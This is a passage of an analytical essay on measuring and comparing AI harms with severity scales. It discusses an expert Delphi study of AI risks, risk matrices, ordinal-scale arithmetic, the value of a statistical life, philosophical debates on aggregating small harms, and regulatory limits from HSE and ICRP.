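The means are too close for their order to matter much. But false information and the concentration of power scored almost the same as weapons, so harm to society evidently doesn't have to rank last on a shared scale, at least when the scale has columns for democracy and rights and the raters are experts on AI risk.

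Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five still had more than a 10% chance: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 stayed above 5%.

An outcome counts as a "catastrophe" if it reaches the highest level in any one category, which is a lower threshold than the word suggests. For financial loss, that level is $100 billion, less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues had set the figure at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because losses from cybercrime and similar causes already exceed that. As a result, a loss of $50 billion is now too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The team decided that a sixth level would add too little precision to justify the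 extra burden on the experts.

The forecasts can look very different from the incident record. An older view of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, *Harm Severity*, had only one incident with direct environmental damage above "negligible", while the experts put the chance of catastrophic environmental harm at 12% even with mitigations. The two are compatible because incident databases miss most diffuse harm, but for the same reason nobody can use the incident record to check the forecast.

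The percentages may be too high, because people who work on AI risk may overestimate it. Saeri and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They chose experts on AI instead of people with a record of accurate forecasts, some of the experts had volunteered, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. The team replies that its estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but that margin is wide enough to cover the difference between 1% and 10%.

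Saeri and colleagues also describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Yet they call for urgent action on the grounds that many risk-management frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable. This argument works only if the percentages are roughly right. The study is stronger evidence of which risks worry specialists than of how likely a catastrophe is.

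Readers also shouldn't combine the figures, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under two of them. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined estimate and warn against inferring one.

Some of the experts weren't sure what they were estimating. One asked whether harm meant an absolute amount or a comparison with a world without AI. The expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works worse for some groups of patients, so fewer of them receive transplants and some die. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover. Compared with that test, the formula might do little extra harm. The scale doesn't specify which comparison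 to use.

These severity ratings don't show who would suffer the harm, so the study used a separate five-point scale of vulnerability, which combines how exposed a party is to a risk with how badly the risk would affect it. Users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public who don't necessarily use the system, both had median ratings of 4 to 5 across nearly all 24 risks. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly got 2. The experts therefore saw people outside the AI industry as highly vulnerable, but the median ratings barely differed between users and bystanders.

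Even the list of parties caused some confusion. One expert wanted an extra category for loan applicants rejected by a bank's AI, because the user is the bank. The definition of affected stakeholders already seems to cover these applicants, but they are easy to overlook in a category that also includes the general public.

### Designs with separate ratings

Other designs rate harm to society, or harm in general, separately. The Australian Government's *Risk consequence rating advice*, written for a pilot framework for assessing the government's own AI systems, has nine criteria and five levels, from "insignificant" to "severe". One criterion covers harm to individuals, communities, businesses and the environment, and another covers public confidence in the government.

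Most of the levels are described without numbers, and higher levels usually mean harm that is both deeper and more widespread. "Severe" harm to the public, for instance, is both profound and widespread, which leaves no obvious level for profound harm to one person. For discrimination, the number of people affected seems to matter more than how badly each is harmed. Limited cases that affect "a small number of individuals" are "minor", even though one wrongly refused payment can lead to someone losing their home. Whether harm can be undone does play a larger part in the advice than in the five-level MIT scale. For access to public services, "minor" problems are reversible and "severe" ones are not.

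Public confidence is a shared good, so it makes sense to rate it separately. But the criterion combines it with the government's reputation, and some of its levels depend on how politicians react. At the highest level, a minister "expresses loss of confidence or trust in agency". The agency is the operator, so this partly measures harm to the operator. A trivial error that causes a scandal could get a higher rating than a serious failure that nobody discovers.

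AIRA-F, a draft system for scoring AI failures by a writer with a medical background, adds its ratings together. It rates seven factors from 1 to 4 and gives some of them extra weight:

score = 2 × (physical safety + mental health + vulnerable people) + 1.5 × ease of accidental triggering + legal impact + weakness of safeguards + societal impact

The levels for societal impact run from no effect beyond individual users, through effects on particular communities and on social trust, to an existential threat to democratic institutions, so both wider and deeper harms rate as worse. But societal impact has half the weight of physical safety, and adding the scores together further reduces its influence. Moving from the lowest societal level to the highest adds three points to the total, less than a tenth of its range.

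The draft also wrongly gives the maximum score as 30. The weights add up to 10.5, so scores run from 10.5 to 42, and no failure can score low enough for the "low" band, which ends at 8. A threat to democracy with every other factor at its lowest would score 13.5, or "medium", for which the draft allows 30 to 90 days. Rescaling the bands would fix the impossible scores but wouldn't make that threat count for more. Under the highest-level rule, the same failure would get the top rating.

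Averaging can hide a severe harm in a similar way. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies on six subjects, including "current harms". The current harms grade draws on nine indicators. Four are safety benchmarks, three cover watermarking, user privacy and protection against removing a model's safeguards, and two new ones cover major incidents and military use. Reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each subject, then averages the six subject grades to get an overall grade.

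Anthropic received the best grade for current harms, a B-, while xAI and Mistral failed. Each reviewer decides whether deeper or wider harm is worse, because the grading has no rule for it. The benchmarks test how a model behaves, so they don't directly measure how badly people are harmed or how many are affected. The institute says the domain probably understates the harm, and lists the concentration of power and effects on education among the things it finds hard to measure.

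The overall grade is also a poor guide to how much harm a company does, because current harms make up only a sixth of it. A company that fell from a B to an F on harm would lose half a grade point overall, and could recover it by improving one full letter grade in each of three other subjects, such as governance and information sharing. The UN Principles reject this kind of offset, though it may be acceptable in a report card on a company's safety practices.

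## Why the same level does not mean the same amount of harm

Averaging or adding ratings treats each level as a quantity, so the step from "negligible" to "minor" severity counts as much as the step from "severe" to "catastrophic". But the order of the levels gives no reason to think that the steps are equal.

### What arithmetic each kind of scale allows

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, and its 19 members never agreed. The psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they were arguing about what "measurement" means. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguished four kinds of scale by how freely someone can change the numbers without losing information.

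| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | Statistics it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Swapping any numbers | Counts, the most common value |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Also medians and percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Also means and standard deviations |
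| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also ratios, such as "twice as long" |

Deaths and dollars are measured on ratio scales, so a loss of $200 is twice a loss of $100, and adding the two gives a meaningful total. Severity levels are ordinal, so an assessor could number them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 2, 3, 10, 100 without changing their order.

Stevens's rule was to use only statistics that still hold after a switch between equally legitimate sets of numbers. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of inches and centimetres, which represent length equally well. The median severity level meets this rule, unlike the mean, because the incident in the middle of a ranked list stays there whatever numbers the assessor gives the levels, as long as they stay in order.

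### How an average can reverse a ranking

Suppose risk A always causes level 3 harm, while risk B has a 60% chance of causing level 2 harm and a 40% chance of causing level 4 harm. Their average scores depend on the numbering:

- With levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, A scores 3 and B scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 4) = 2.8.
- With levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 10, 100, A scores 3 and B scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 10) = 5.2.

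A looks worse with the even numbering and B looks worse with the uneven one, though neither risk has changed.

Dollar amounts show how far off the even numbering can be in the same example. On the five-level scale from MIT FutureTech, a loss of $100,000 is level 2, $10 million is level 3 and $1 billion is level 4. If A always costs $10 million, and B has a 60% chance of costing $100,000 and a 40% chance of costing $1 billion, then B's expected loss is about $400 million, 40 times A's, yet B has the lower average level. Most levels in the financial column start at 100 times the loss of the level below, so numbering them 1 to 5 is roughly like taking a logarithm, and averaging logarithms reduces the weight of the largest losses.

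The median avoids this problem but has a worse one, since it is no use for assessing rare disasters. B's median is level 2, and it would still be level 2 if B had a 49% chance of killing more than a million people.

Some rankings hold whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. If one risk is at least as likely as another to reach or exceed each level, its average can't be lower. A and B can't be ranked this way, because A is more likely to reach level 3 and B is more likely to reach level 4.

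In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the order of two risks depends on how many points a "catastrophic" rating is worth. Competitive dynamics scored slightly higher than power centralisation, although experts thought power centralisation more likely to end in catastrophe. If "catastrophic" counted as 8 instead of 5, power centralisation would score higher, at 4.01 to 3.99. Neither gap is large enough to be reliable.

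The choice of numbers matters more for false information, which scored almost the same as weapons and cyberattacks when the levels were treated as evenly spaced. If "catastrophic" counted as 100 and the other levels kept their numbers, false information would score 15.6 and weapons 23.4. Power centralisation, also largely a harm to society, would score 20.6.

One objection is that some ways of numbering are more reasonable than others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examines survey questions with ordered answers, where renumbering the answers can change even the direction of a result. It questions whether every numbering that keeps the order deserves equal weight, and proposes measuring how far each one departs from even spacing. That makes sense for survey questions, where even spacing may be a fair first guess. But the dollar and death thresholds for severity levels are very far from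 evenly spaced, which is a reason to doubt the usual numbering.

Stevens himself thought averages of ordinal data often gave useful results, and he didn't want to ban them. But he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the gaps between levels are unequal.

### The price of a life on the five-level scale

An assessor can avoid averages by using only the highest level a harm reaches in any category, as MIT FutureTech told its experts to do. But this rule assumes that level 4 in one category is about as bad as level 4 in another.

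Economists can check this for deaths and money. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million. The figure reflects what people will give up for slightly more safety, not the price of a named person's life. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

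At that value, eight deaths are worse than a loss of $100 million, where level 4 begins in the financial column. Yet the physical column keeps eight deaths at level 3. About 7,040 deaths are equivalent to $100 billion, where financial level 5 begins, but the physical column stays at level 4 until a million people have died. (These comparisons take "casualties" to mean deaths.)

| Threshold | Financial column | Equivalent deaths at $14.2 million each | Physical column | Value of a life that would make the columns match |
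|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | $1 million | Less than one | 1 death | $1 million |
| Level 4 | $100 million | About 7 | 100 deaths | $1 million |
| Level 5 | $100 billion | About 7,040 | 1 million deaths | $100,000 |

No single value of a life makes the two columns match at every level. A value of $1 million, about a fourteenth of the official US figure, works for levels 3 and 4, but level 5 needs $100,000. A harm measured in money therefore reaches the top level far more easily than one measured in deaths. A loss of $100 billion, about $12 for each person alive, gets the same level as a million deaths.

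The gap in the financial column between $10 billion and $100 billion adds to the problem, because losses in that range are equivalent to about 700 to 7,040 deaths.

The official value of a life is open to dispute. At the US Department of Transportation's 2012 figure of $9.1 million, it would have taken 11 deaths to pass $100 million. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the value for children, which at today's figure would reduce the number to four children's deaths. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the proposal. But even the largest of these changes is small compared with the mismatch at level 5, where the official value is 142 times the value that would make the columns match.

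Deaths and money are easier to compare, because people often trade small risks of death against money and economists can observe those choices. Nobody has a similar exchange rate for voter suppression. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that equal levels "might not be equivalent", and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in harm to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths rated at the same level. If so, level 5 would include both a loss of $100 billion and a harm about 14,000 times as bad.

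They tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it, and adjusted the thresholds in response. They think solving the problem properly would need a separate study to agree on the levels. They also suspect that experts can picture a security disaster reaching a threshold more easily than a gradual social or economic change. If that is right, the ratings may be too low for slow harms in particular, and asking more experts wouldn't correct the error.

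### A dead worker and 50 million small losses

This matters most when an assessor compares harm to a system's operator with harm to a population. Suppose a warehouse robot kills the worker who operates it. Suppose also that supermarkets use an AI assistant to plan deliveries, and its mistakes spoil food, costing each of 50 million customers $5. The customers are bystanders because they have never dealt with the assistant.

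The worker's death is level 3. The level for the spoiled food depends on what the assessor counts as one case:

| One case | Loss | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | $5 | 1 |
| A town with 100,000 customers | $500,000 | 2 |
| A region with 1 million customers | $5 million | 3 |
| All 50 million customers | $250 million | 4 |

The spoiled food can therefore rank below, equal to or above the death, even when assessors agree on the facts. The choice of case affects the robot's rating much less. Even if the same model of robot killed one worker in each of 99 warehouses, the deaths would be level 3 whether the assessor rated them separately or together.

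An assessor who has rated each customer separately can't correct the mistake by adding up the levels. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an international standard which warns that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. Dollar losses can be added, so this part of the problem is simple to solve if somebody has the figures for every customer. The assessor should total the losses first and then choose a level.

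The assessor still has to compare the $250 million total with the worker's death. At the official US value of a life, the spoiled food is as bad as losing 17 or 18 lives. The two harms would be equal if 2.84 million customers, rather than 50 million, had each lost $5. The worker's death would be worse than the full $250 million loss only if a life were worth more than that.

Many people will still think the death is obviously worse. A few may value a life at $250 million, but I suspect most would reject the calculation whatever value it put on a life, because no customer lost anything that matters much.

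### Whether small losses can add up to a death

In a well-known example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching. Bertram doubts that this view is as widely shared as Scanlon needs it to be.

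Scanlon's reason is that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects individually. No viewer can complain of anything as bad as what Jones is suffering, and viewers can't pool their complaints. By the same reasoning, each supermarket customer can complain only of a $5 loss, so the worker's death is worse however many customers there are.

Zhang (2024) explains in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon would still count the number of people harmed when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. Permanent paralysis is less bad than death, but most people would let one person die to save enough others from it. A headache isn't relevant to a death, and presumably neither is a loss of $5.

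Scanlon's view gives an assessor a reason to rate only some diffuse harms low. A $250 million loss could be $5 from each of 50 million people or $250,000 from each of 1,000 people, some of whom would lose their homes. Both are level 4 in the financial column. Someone who agrees with Scanlon would need to know how much each person lost, which the total doesn't show. A fall in hiring that shuts thousands of young people out of an occupation might be weighed against a death even on Scanlon's view, because each of them loses something serious.

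Zhang objects that Scanlon never explains what makes one harm relevant to another. Scanlon later admitted that the part of the book about numbers seemed "least satisfactory". Zhang still defends a version of the idea, in which a serious interest still counts when somebody's life is at stake but a trivial one does not.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues in small steps that enough headaches would be worse than a death. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to some terrible injury that would be worse than one death if enough people suffered it. The conclusion follows if every step is right and "worse than" carries over from each step to the next.

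One way to resist the argument is to deny one of its steps, most likely the last. But anyone who denies the last step has to say that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks seriously about this believes it.

The other way is to deny that "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. Larry Temkin, another philosopher, uses similar chains to question this. One starts with a life containing two years of excruciating torture. Each later life contains a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer, which seems worse overall than the pain before it. The last life contains only a mildly annoying hangnail for a very long time, yet the torture seems worse than the hangnail.

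An ordered scale places every harm at level 4 above every harm at level 3, and every harm at level 3 above every harm at level 2. This works only if "worse than" is transitive. If Temkin is right that harm A can be worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, then no ordered scale can rank all three correctly, however well its thresholds are chosen.

Norcross replies with an example in which the driver of a runaway trolley has to choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If "worse than" is not transitive, each option could be worse than one of the others, and the driver would have no acceptable choice. That would be uncomfortable, but it doesn't prove such situations are impossible.

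Norcross's reply to one of Temkin's models is more useful to people who design scales. Temkin suggested that two years of torture might score 7 for badness, while a hangnail could never score more than 1 however long it lasted. Norcross points out that if every life in the chain is worse than the one before, the scores must keep rising from 7, so the chain can never reach the hangnail. Anyone who caps a scale this way has to accept that at least one life in the chain is not worse than the one before.

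The physical column of the five-level scale has such a cap, since injuries without deaths can't be rated above level 2, but the financial column has none. Suppose the delivery assistant had given each of its 50 million bystanders a mild headache instead of costing them $5. The rating would fall from level 4 to level 1, though many people would pay $5 to avoid a headache. The two columns are based on different moral theories, and an assessor who takes the highest level from any column is using both.

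### Small risks that people accept every day

Norcross thinks most people already accept trading lives for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, yet few people think the country is obliged to adopt one. The benefit of driving faster is mostly convenience.

A death caused by a higher speed limit doesn't count for less than the death of the worker killed by the robot just because nobody knows who will die. Norcross supports this with the example of a governor who learns that a disaster in New York has left a handful of survivors. Killing them with a hydrogen bomb, so that nobody ever finds out who they were, would be no better than listing their names and killing them one by one. This is also a good reason not to discount the statistical victims of a diffuse harm.

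*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives a shorter argument from risk. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, because about five of them would die. It is also better for those five million to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for a day. One death is therefore better than five million such headaches.

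The same argument works for the spoiled food. One death is less bad than 50 million people each running a one-in-three-million risk of dying, which would kill about 17 of them. At the official US value, avoiding that risk is worth about $4.70 to each person, so they would rather run it than lose $5. If so, one death is less bad than 50 million people each losing $5.

*Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty, 2013) describes an inconsistency between two common views. Many people think it is wrong to cure a crowd's headaches instead of saving a life, but acceptable to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure that person's headache. If a doctor takes that risk with enough patients, at least one of them will probably die.

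*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) describes another of Parfit's arguments, which relies on repetition. Suppose a rule always favours giving one person an extra year of life over giving any number of other people an extra minute. If a million people apply the rule once for each of them, everyone gains a year. If they had chosen the minutes every time, each would have gained 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years, so a rule meant to protect the individual leaves everyone worse off.

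These arguments are strong when the same people share the risks and the benefits. Drivers benefit from the higher speed limit and also risk dying because of it, and in Parfit's example everybody gets a turn at the extra year. But warehouse workers face the robot every day, while most of the people who benefit from cheap deliveries never go near it. Repeating a policy that sacrifices a worker to save customers $5 each would not leave the workers better off.

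The five-level scale rates $5 losses by their total, so it ranks the spoiled food above the worker's death, a ranking that Norcross's reasoning supports and Scanlon's rules out. Assessors can't wait for philosophers to agree, but they should know that using the scale means siding with Norcross on this question.

### What happens when likelihood comes in

Companies usually combine severity with likelihood before they decide what to do. A common tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood levels along one side and severity levels along the other. Each cell has a colour or a label such as "low", "medium" or "high".

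Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. It can also give the same label to risks of very different sizes. In the physical column, 100 deaths and 900,000 deaths are both level 4, even before likelihood is considered.

Cox's most worrying result is for risks where the more severe harms are the less frequent ones. For these, a matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random. To see how, put frequency and severity on scales from 0 to 1, call anything above 0.5 "high", and suppose that the two always add up to 0.75. Take two hazards:

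- Severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 gives a risk of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. High severity and low frequency make it "medium".
- Severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 gives a risk of 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. Both are low, so it is "low".

The "low" risk is four times as large as the "medium" one. In this example, every risk in the "medium" cells is smaller than every risk in the "low" cell.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because safety work focuses on making the worst hazards rare. The pattern also fits many AI harms, where small losses are frequent and deaths are rare.

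They tested for this problem using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on 12 infections that could spread through donated blood. More serious infections were rarer (a rank correlation of −0.81). But the matrix did better than Cox's result might suggest, since infections in higher categories also had higher calculated risks. They found a reversal only after adding invented cases that followed the same trend. Within the lowest category, calculated risks differed by a factor of 1,000.

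This is decent evidence that the worst failure is less common in practice than in theory. However, the team had to choose numbers for the severity levels and made each ten times the one below. On that scale, the Epstein–Barr virus, which was in 90% of donors, had a risk of 90 and HIV had a risk of 0.1. If the multiple had been 100, Epstein–Barr would have scored 900 and HIV 1,000, and the matrix would have put them in the wrong order. The test therefore depends on the same arbitrary numbering as the averages.

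Cox also argues that nobody can assign an objective severity level to an uncertain outcome. Risk B from earlier has a 60% chance of level 2 harm and a 40% chance of level 4 harm. One assessor might record the most likely outcome, level 2, while a more cautious colleague records the worst, level 4. Both have followed the instructions, and a manager who sees only the number can't tell which method produced it.

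Cox also warns against using the categories to divide a safety budget. A matrix doesn't show how much a company could reduce each risk or what that would cost. If $1 million would prevent the food losses and no affordable change would make the robot safer, the company should fix the food assistant first even if the robot rates higher.

### When rough levels are good enough

Supporters of severity levels can reply that people use them to set priorities, not to measure harm exactly. A team with forty possible harms and a month before release needs to know where to start. Vatanpour and colleagues roughly agree. They think building a matrix can get staff talking about what might go wrong, and that organisations should keep using matrices as long as the results are only one input to decisions.

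Some statisticians also think Stevens's categories are too strict. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson criticise software designers for building the categories into statistical packages despite long-standing objections and later advances in data analysis. An average that breaks Stevens's rule may still be useful if a different numbering would give the same answer.

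The defence works when the gap between two harms is large and the assessor measured both the same way. An image editor that undresses children in photos is clearly worse than one that sometimes crops photos badly, and seeing this doesn't require a ratio scale. Levels are also fairly safe for comparing harms of one kind, such as faults in a driverless taxi that hurt pedestrians. A quick check is to try another reasonable numbering, unit or value of a life. If the order stays the same, the rough levels were good enough for that comparison.

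The comparison between the robot and the delivery assistant fails this check, because which one ranks higher depends on the unit and, even with the full total, on whether small losses can outweigh a death. Many comparisons between harm to an operator and harm to society also fail it. An assessor can still put both kinds of harm on one list to decide what to investigate first, but two harms at level 4 may share only the need for attention soon.

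Levels can fail even as a sorting tool if a low rating ends the investigation. An injured person may still complain or sue, but few people would do so over $5 of spoiled food. If a company rates each complaint separately and closes every one rated level 1, it will never discover that it has cost its customers $250 million. When harm is spread across many people, sorting by level is safe only if someone adds up the losses before the company closes the complaints.

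## Stricter limits for the public and other alternatives to one scale

An assessor doesn't have to put the warehouse robot that killed its operator on the same scale as the delivery assistant that cost 50 million customers $5 each. Regulators of factories and nuclear plants have dealt with different kinds of harm for decades, often using separate limits, curves or prices instead of one set of levels. To try these methods on the two cases, suppose 20,000 people operate this model of robot, the robots kill one of them a year, and the $250 million of spoiled food is also a yearly loss.

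### Lower limits for the public than for workers

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets different limits depending on who faces the risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides yearly risks of death into three regions:

| Region | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
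| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

HSE normally rules out an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits. If a risk is tolerable, the company still has to add precautions until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. HSE then describes the risk as "as low as reasonably practicable".

Risktec, a safety consultancy, writes that hazardous industries in other countries generally use the same limits. HSE chose 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers because it was close to the risk people in the most dangerous jobs already faced. It set the limit for the public ten times lower.

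HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, which is close to the robot's risk of 1 in 20,000. A robot four times as dangerous would still be within the limit for its operators but would exceed the limit for shoppers.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) also separates workers from the public. Its 2007 recommendations limit workers to 20 millisieverts of radiation a year, averaged over five years, and the public to 1 millisievert a year. Each millisievert adds roughly 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. A year at the workers' limit carries a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and a year at the public limit about 1 in 20,000. According to the Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit*, the workers' limit comes from a judgement that about 1,000 millisieverts over a working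 life is just tolerable.

These limits protect each person but don't restrict how many people a company exposes. If 50 million people each received 1 millisievert, nobody would exceed the limit, but about 2,500 of them would eventually die of cancer. Radiation rules therefore also require doses to be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which reduces the total. But as ICRP explains, a plan that minimises harm to the whole population can leave a few people bearing much more of it than others, which individual limits prevent. A regulator can adopt both rules without settling the dispute between Scanlon, whose view supports the limits, and Norcross, whose view supports ALARA.

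The assistant shows why the second rule is necessary. A limit on the risk of death doesn't apply to it, and it would meet a limit of $100 a year on any customer's loss. Only a duty to reduce customers' total loss would make the supermarkets fix it.

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed dropping the ALARA duty while keeping the separate limits for workers and the public. *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, from ANS, notes that a report from Idaho National Laboratory had recommended raising both limits. NRC (2026) argues that ALARA can add cost and complexity without a measurable gain in safety. In Fortune (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases without breaching the limits, while a nuclear consultant calls ALARA a "moving target". An AI regulator could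 expect the same complaint about a duty to keep reducing small harms, because such a duty has no obvious end, whereas a company can easily check whether it has met a fixed limit.

### Which of the reasons apply to AI

ICRP's first reason for protecting the public more strictly is that workers usually benefit from the activity that exposes them, while individual members of the public may get little or nothing from it. This resembles Li and colleagues' argument about bystanders and has the same weakness, because some bystanders do benefit. The reasoning applies fully to Daisy Dixon, who gained nothing from Grok's pictures of her, but less well to supermarket customers, who may pay lower prices because of the assistant.

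A better reason for stricter public limits is that workers can be trained and monitored. Nuclear workers learn how to reduce their exposure and wear devices that record it. A warehouse can similarly train the robot's operators and log near misses, but no company can train everyone who appears in a photograph. ICRP therefore concludes that public exposure usually has to be controlled at the source. For an image editor, that means blocking requests to undress real people instead of advising women to post fewer pictures.

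Regulators have also argued that workers have some choice about the risks they take. With many AI systems, that is doubtful. A warehouse worker whose employer brings in robots may have little more choice than a passer-by. But this is a reason to protect the worker better, and doesn't justify weaker protection for the passer-by.

The public also includes children and people who are ill. HSE uses different criteria when someone wants to build a school or hospital near a hazardous plant. This reason for stricter limits clearly applies to chatbots and image editors, which can harm children who have never used them.

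HSE is stricter before construction than after it. It generally advises against new housing near a major chemical plant if the yearly risk of death there is above 10 in a million, a tenth of the usual public limit. Refusing permission costs much less than making an existing development safer. Similarly, holding back a new feature costs a company less than withdrawing one that millions of people use, which supports a stricter standard before release.

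Another useful idea is HSE's "hypothetical person", someone with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a worker who spends exactly forty hours a week near it. Because that relation is fixed, a company can't lower its apparent risk by replacing its workers every few months. An AI assessor could define a hypothetical teenager whose classmates all have an image editor, and so assess harm to a bystander without first finding a real victim.

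The radiation limits are harder to copy because they apply to the sum of a person's doses from all regulated sources. ICRP also recommends a lower ceiling for each source, so that several plants don't together expose one person to too much radiation while each stays under its own ceiling. Nobody can add up a woman's exposure to every image editor, and a loss of privacy has no unit like the millisievert.

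The numerical limits therefore apply best to robots and driverless cars, because these can kill people and an assessor can count their risks. For privacy or trust, an assessor can use only the principle that people with less benefit, training or choice deserve more protection. The factor of ten was a judgement about risks of death, and the reasoning behind it doesn't show that it would be right for other harms.

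### Curves for accidents that kill many people

An activity can be safe for each individual and still carry a serious risk of disaster. Engineers examine the risk of disaster separately using an FN curve (for frequency and number), which plots how often an accident could kill *N* or more people against *N*.

Suppose a chemical site could have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Yearly chance | Deaths |
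|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 in 500 | 5 |
| Fire | 1 in 10,000 | 60 |
| Explosion | 1 in 50,000 | 300 |

At *N* = 1, the curve includes all three accidents, which together happen about once in 470 years. At *N* = 50, it includes only the fire and the explosion, which together happen about once in 8,300 years. At *N* = 100, only the explosion is left. The curve cannot rise as *N* increases, because any accident that kills 100 people also kills at least 50.

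HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The example site meets this limit. If the fire were twice as likely, such an accident would be expected about once in 4,500 years and the site would fail. Yet if 6,000 people lived nearby and shared the risk equally, each would have a yearly risk of death of only about 1 in 214,000, far below the public limit, so the curve shows a danger that the individual limit misses.

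HSE's threshold comes from a study of industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. After safety improvements there, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the threshold may not be valid for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, so it would be a weak basis for a rule about chatbots.

FN curves show diffuse harm poorly because they count deaths per event. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 5,000 people a year in separate conversations, the curve would show 5,000 events a year at *N* = 1 and none at *N* = 2, and the chatbot would easily pass HSE's test. The robot also passes because it kills one person at a time, and the assistant doesn't appear on the curve because it kills nobody. An assessor could plot dollars instead of deaths, but each spoiled delivery would still be a tiny event.

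One answer is to treat a year of harm as a single event. The 5,000 deaths would then fail the test, but so would cars and staircases, because HSE based its threshold on sudden accidents at one site. A better answer is that the curve was not meant for this kind of harm, and that its omission matters only if someone takes a good curve as proof that a product is safe.

For some AI systems, the main worry is a disaster, such as a faulty update that could make every driverless taxi in a city ignore red lights. California's SB 53 has a similar threshold for a single incident, but it doesn't specify how likely such an incident has to be. An FN curve would add that information if anyone had reliable frequencies. Chemical engineers have decades of records for valves and pumps, but a new AI model may have been in use for only a few months.

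### Pricing harm in money or healthy years

Conversion to a common unit deals with diffuse harm much better. The assessor sets a price for each kind of harm and adds everything up:

total harm = sum of (number of people harmed × price of the harm to each)

Radiation regulators do this with small doses. The NRC's guidance in NUREG-1530 values each person-rem of avoided dose at $5,200. One person-rem is a dose of 10 millisieverts to one person, or a thousandth of that to each of a thousand people. At the risk per millisievert given earlier, that dose has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a fatal cancer, so the value per death is roughly $10 million.

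Suppose a filter would reduce the dose to each of 100,000 residents by 0.01 millisieverts. No resident or doctor could detect the difference, but the total reduction is 100 person-rem, which is worth $520,000 at this price. A filter costing $400,000 is therefore worth buying.

The other common unit is a year of healthy life. Health economists count the years that people lose by dying early, then add years spent ill or injured. Each of these counts as a fraction of a lost year, depending on how bad the condition is:

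healthy years lost = (deaths × years lost per death) + (cases × years of illness × weight from 0 to 1)

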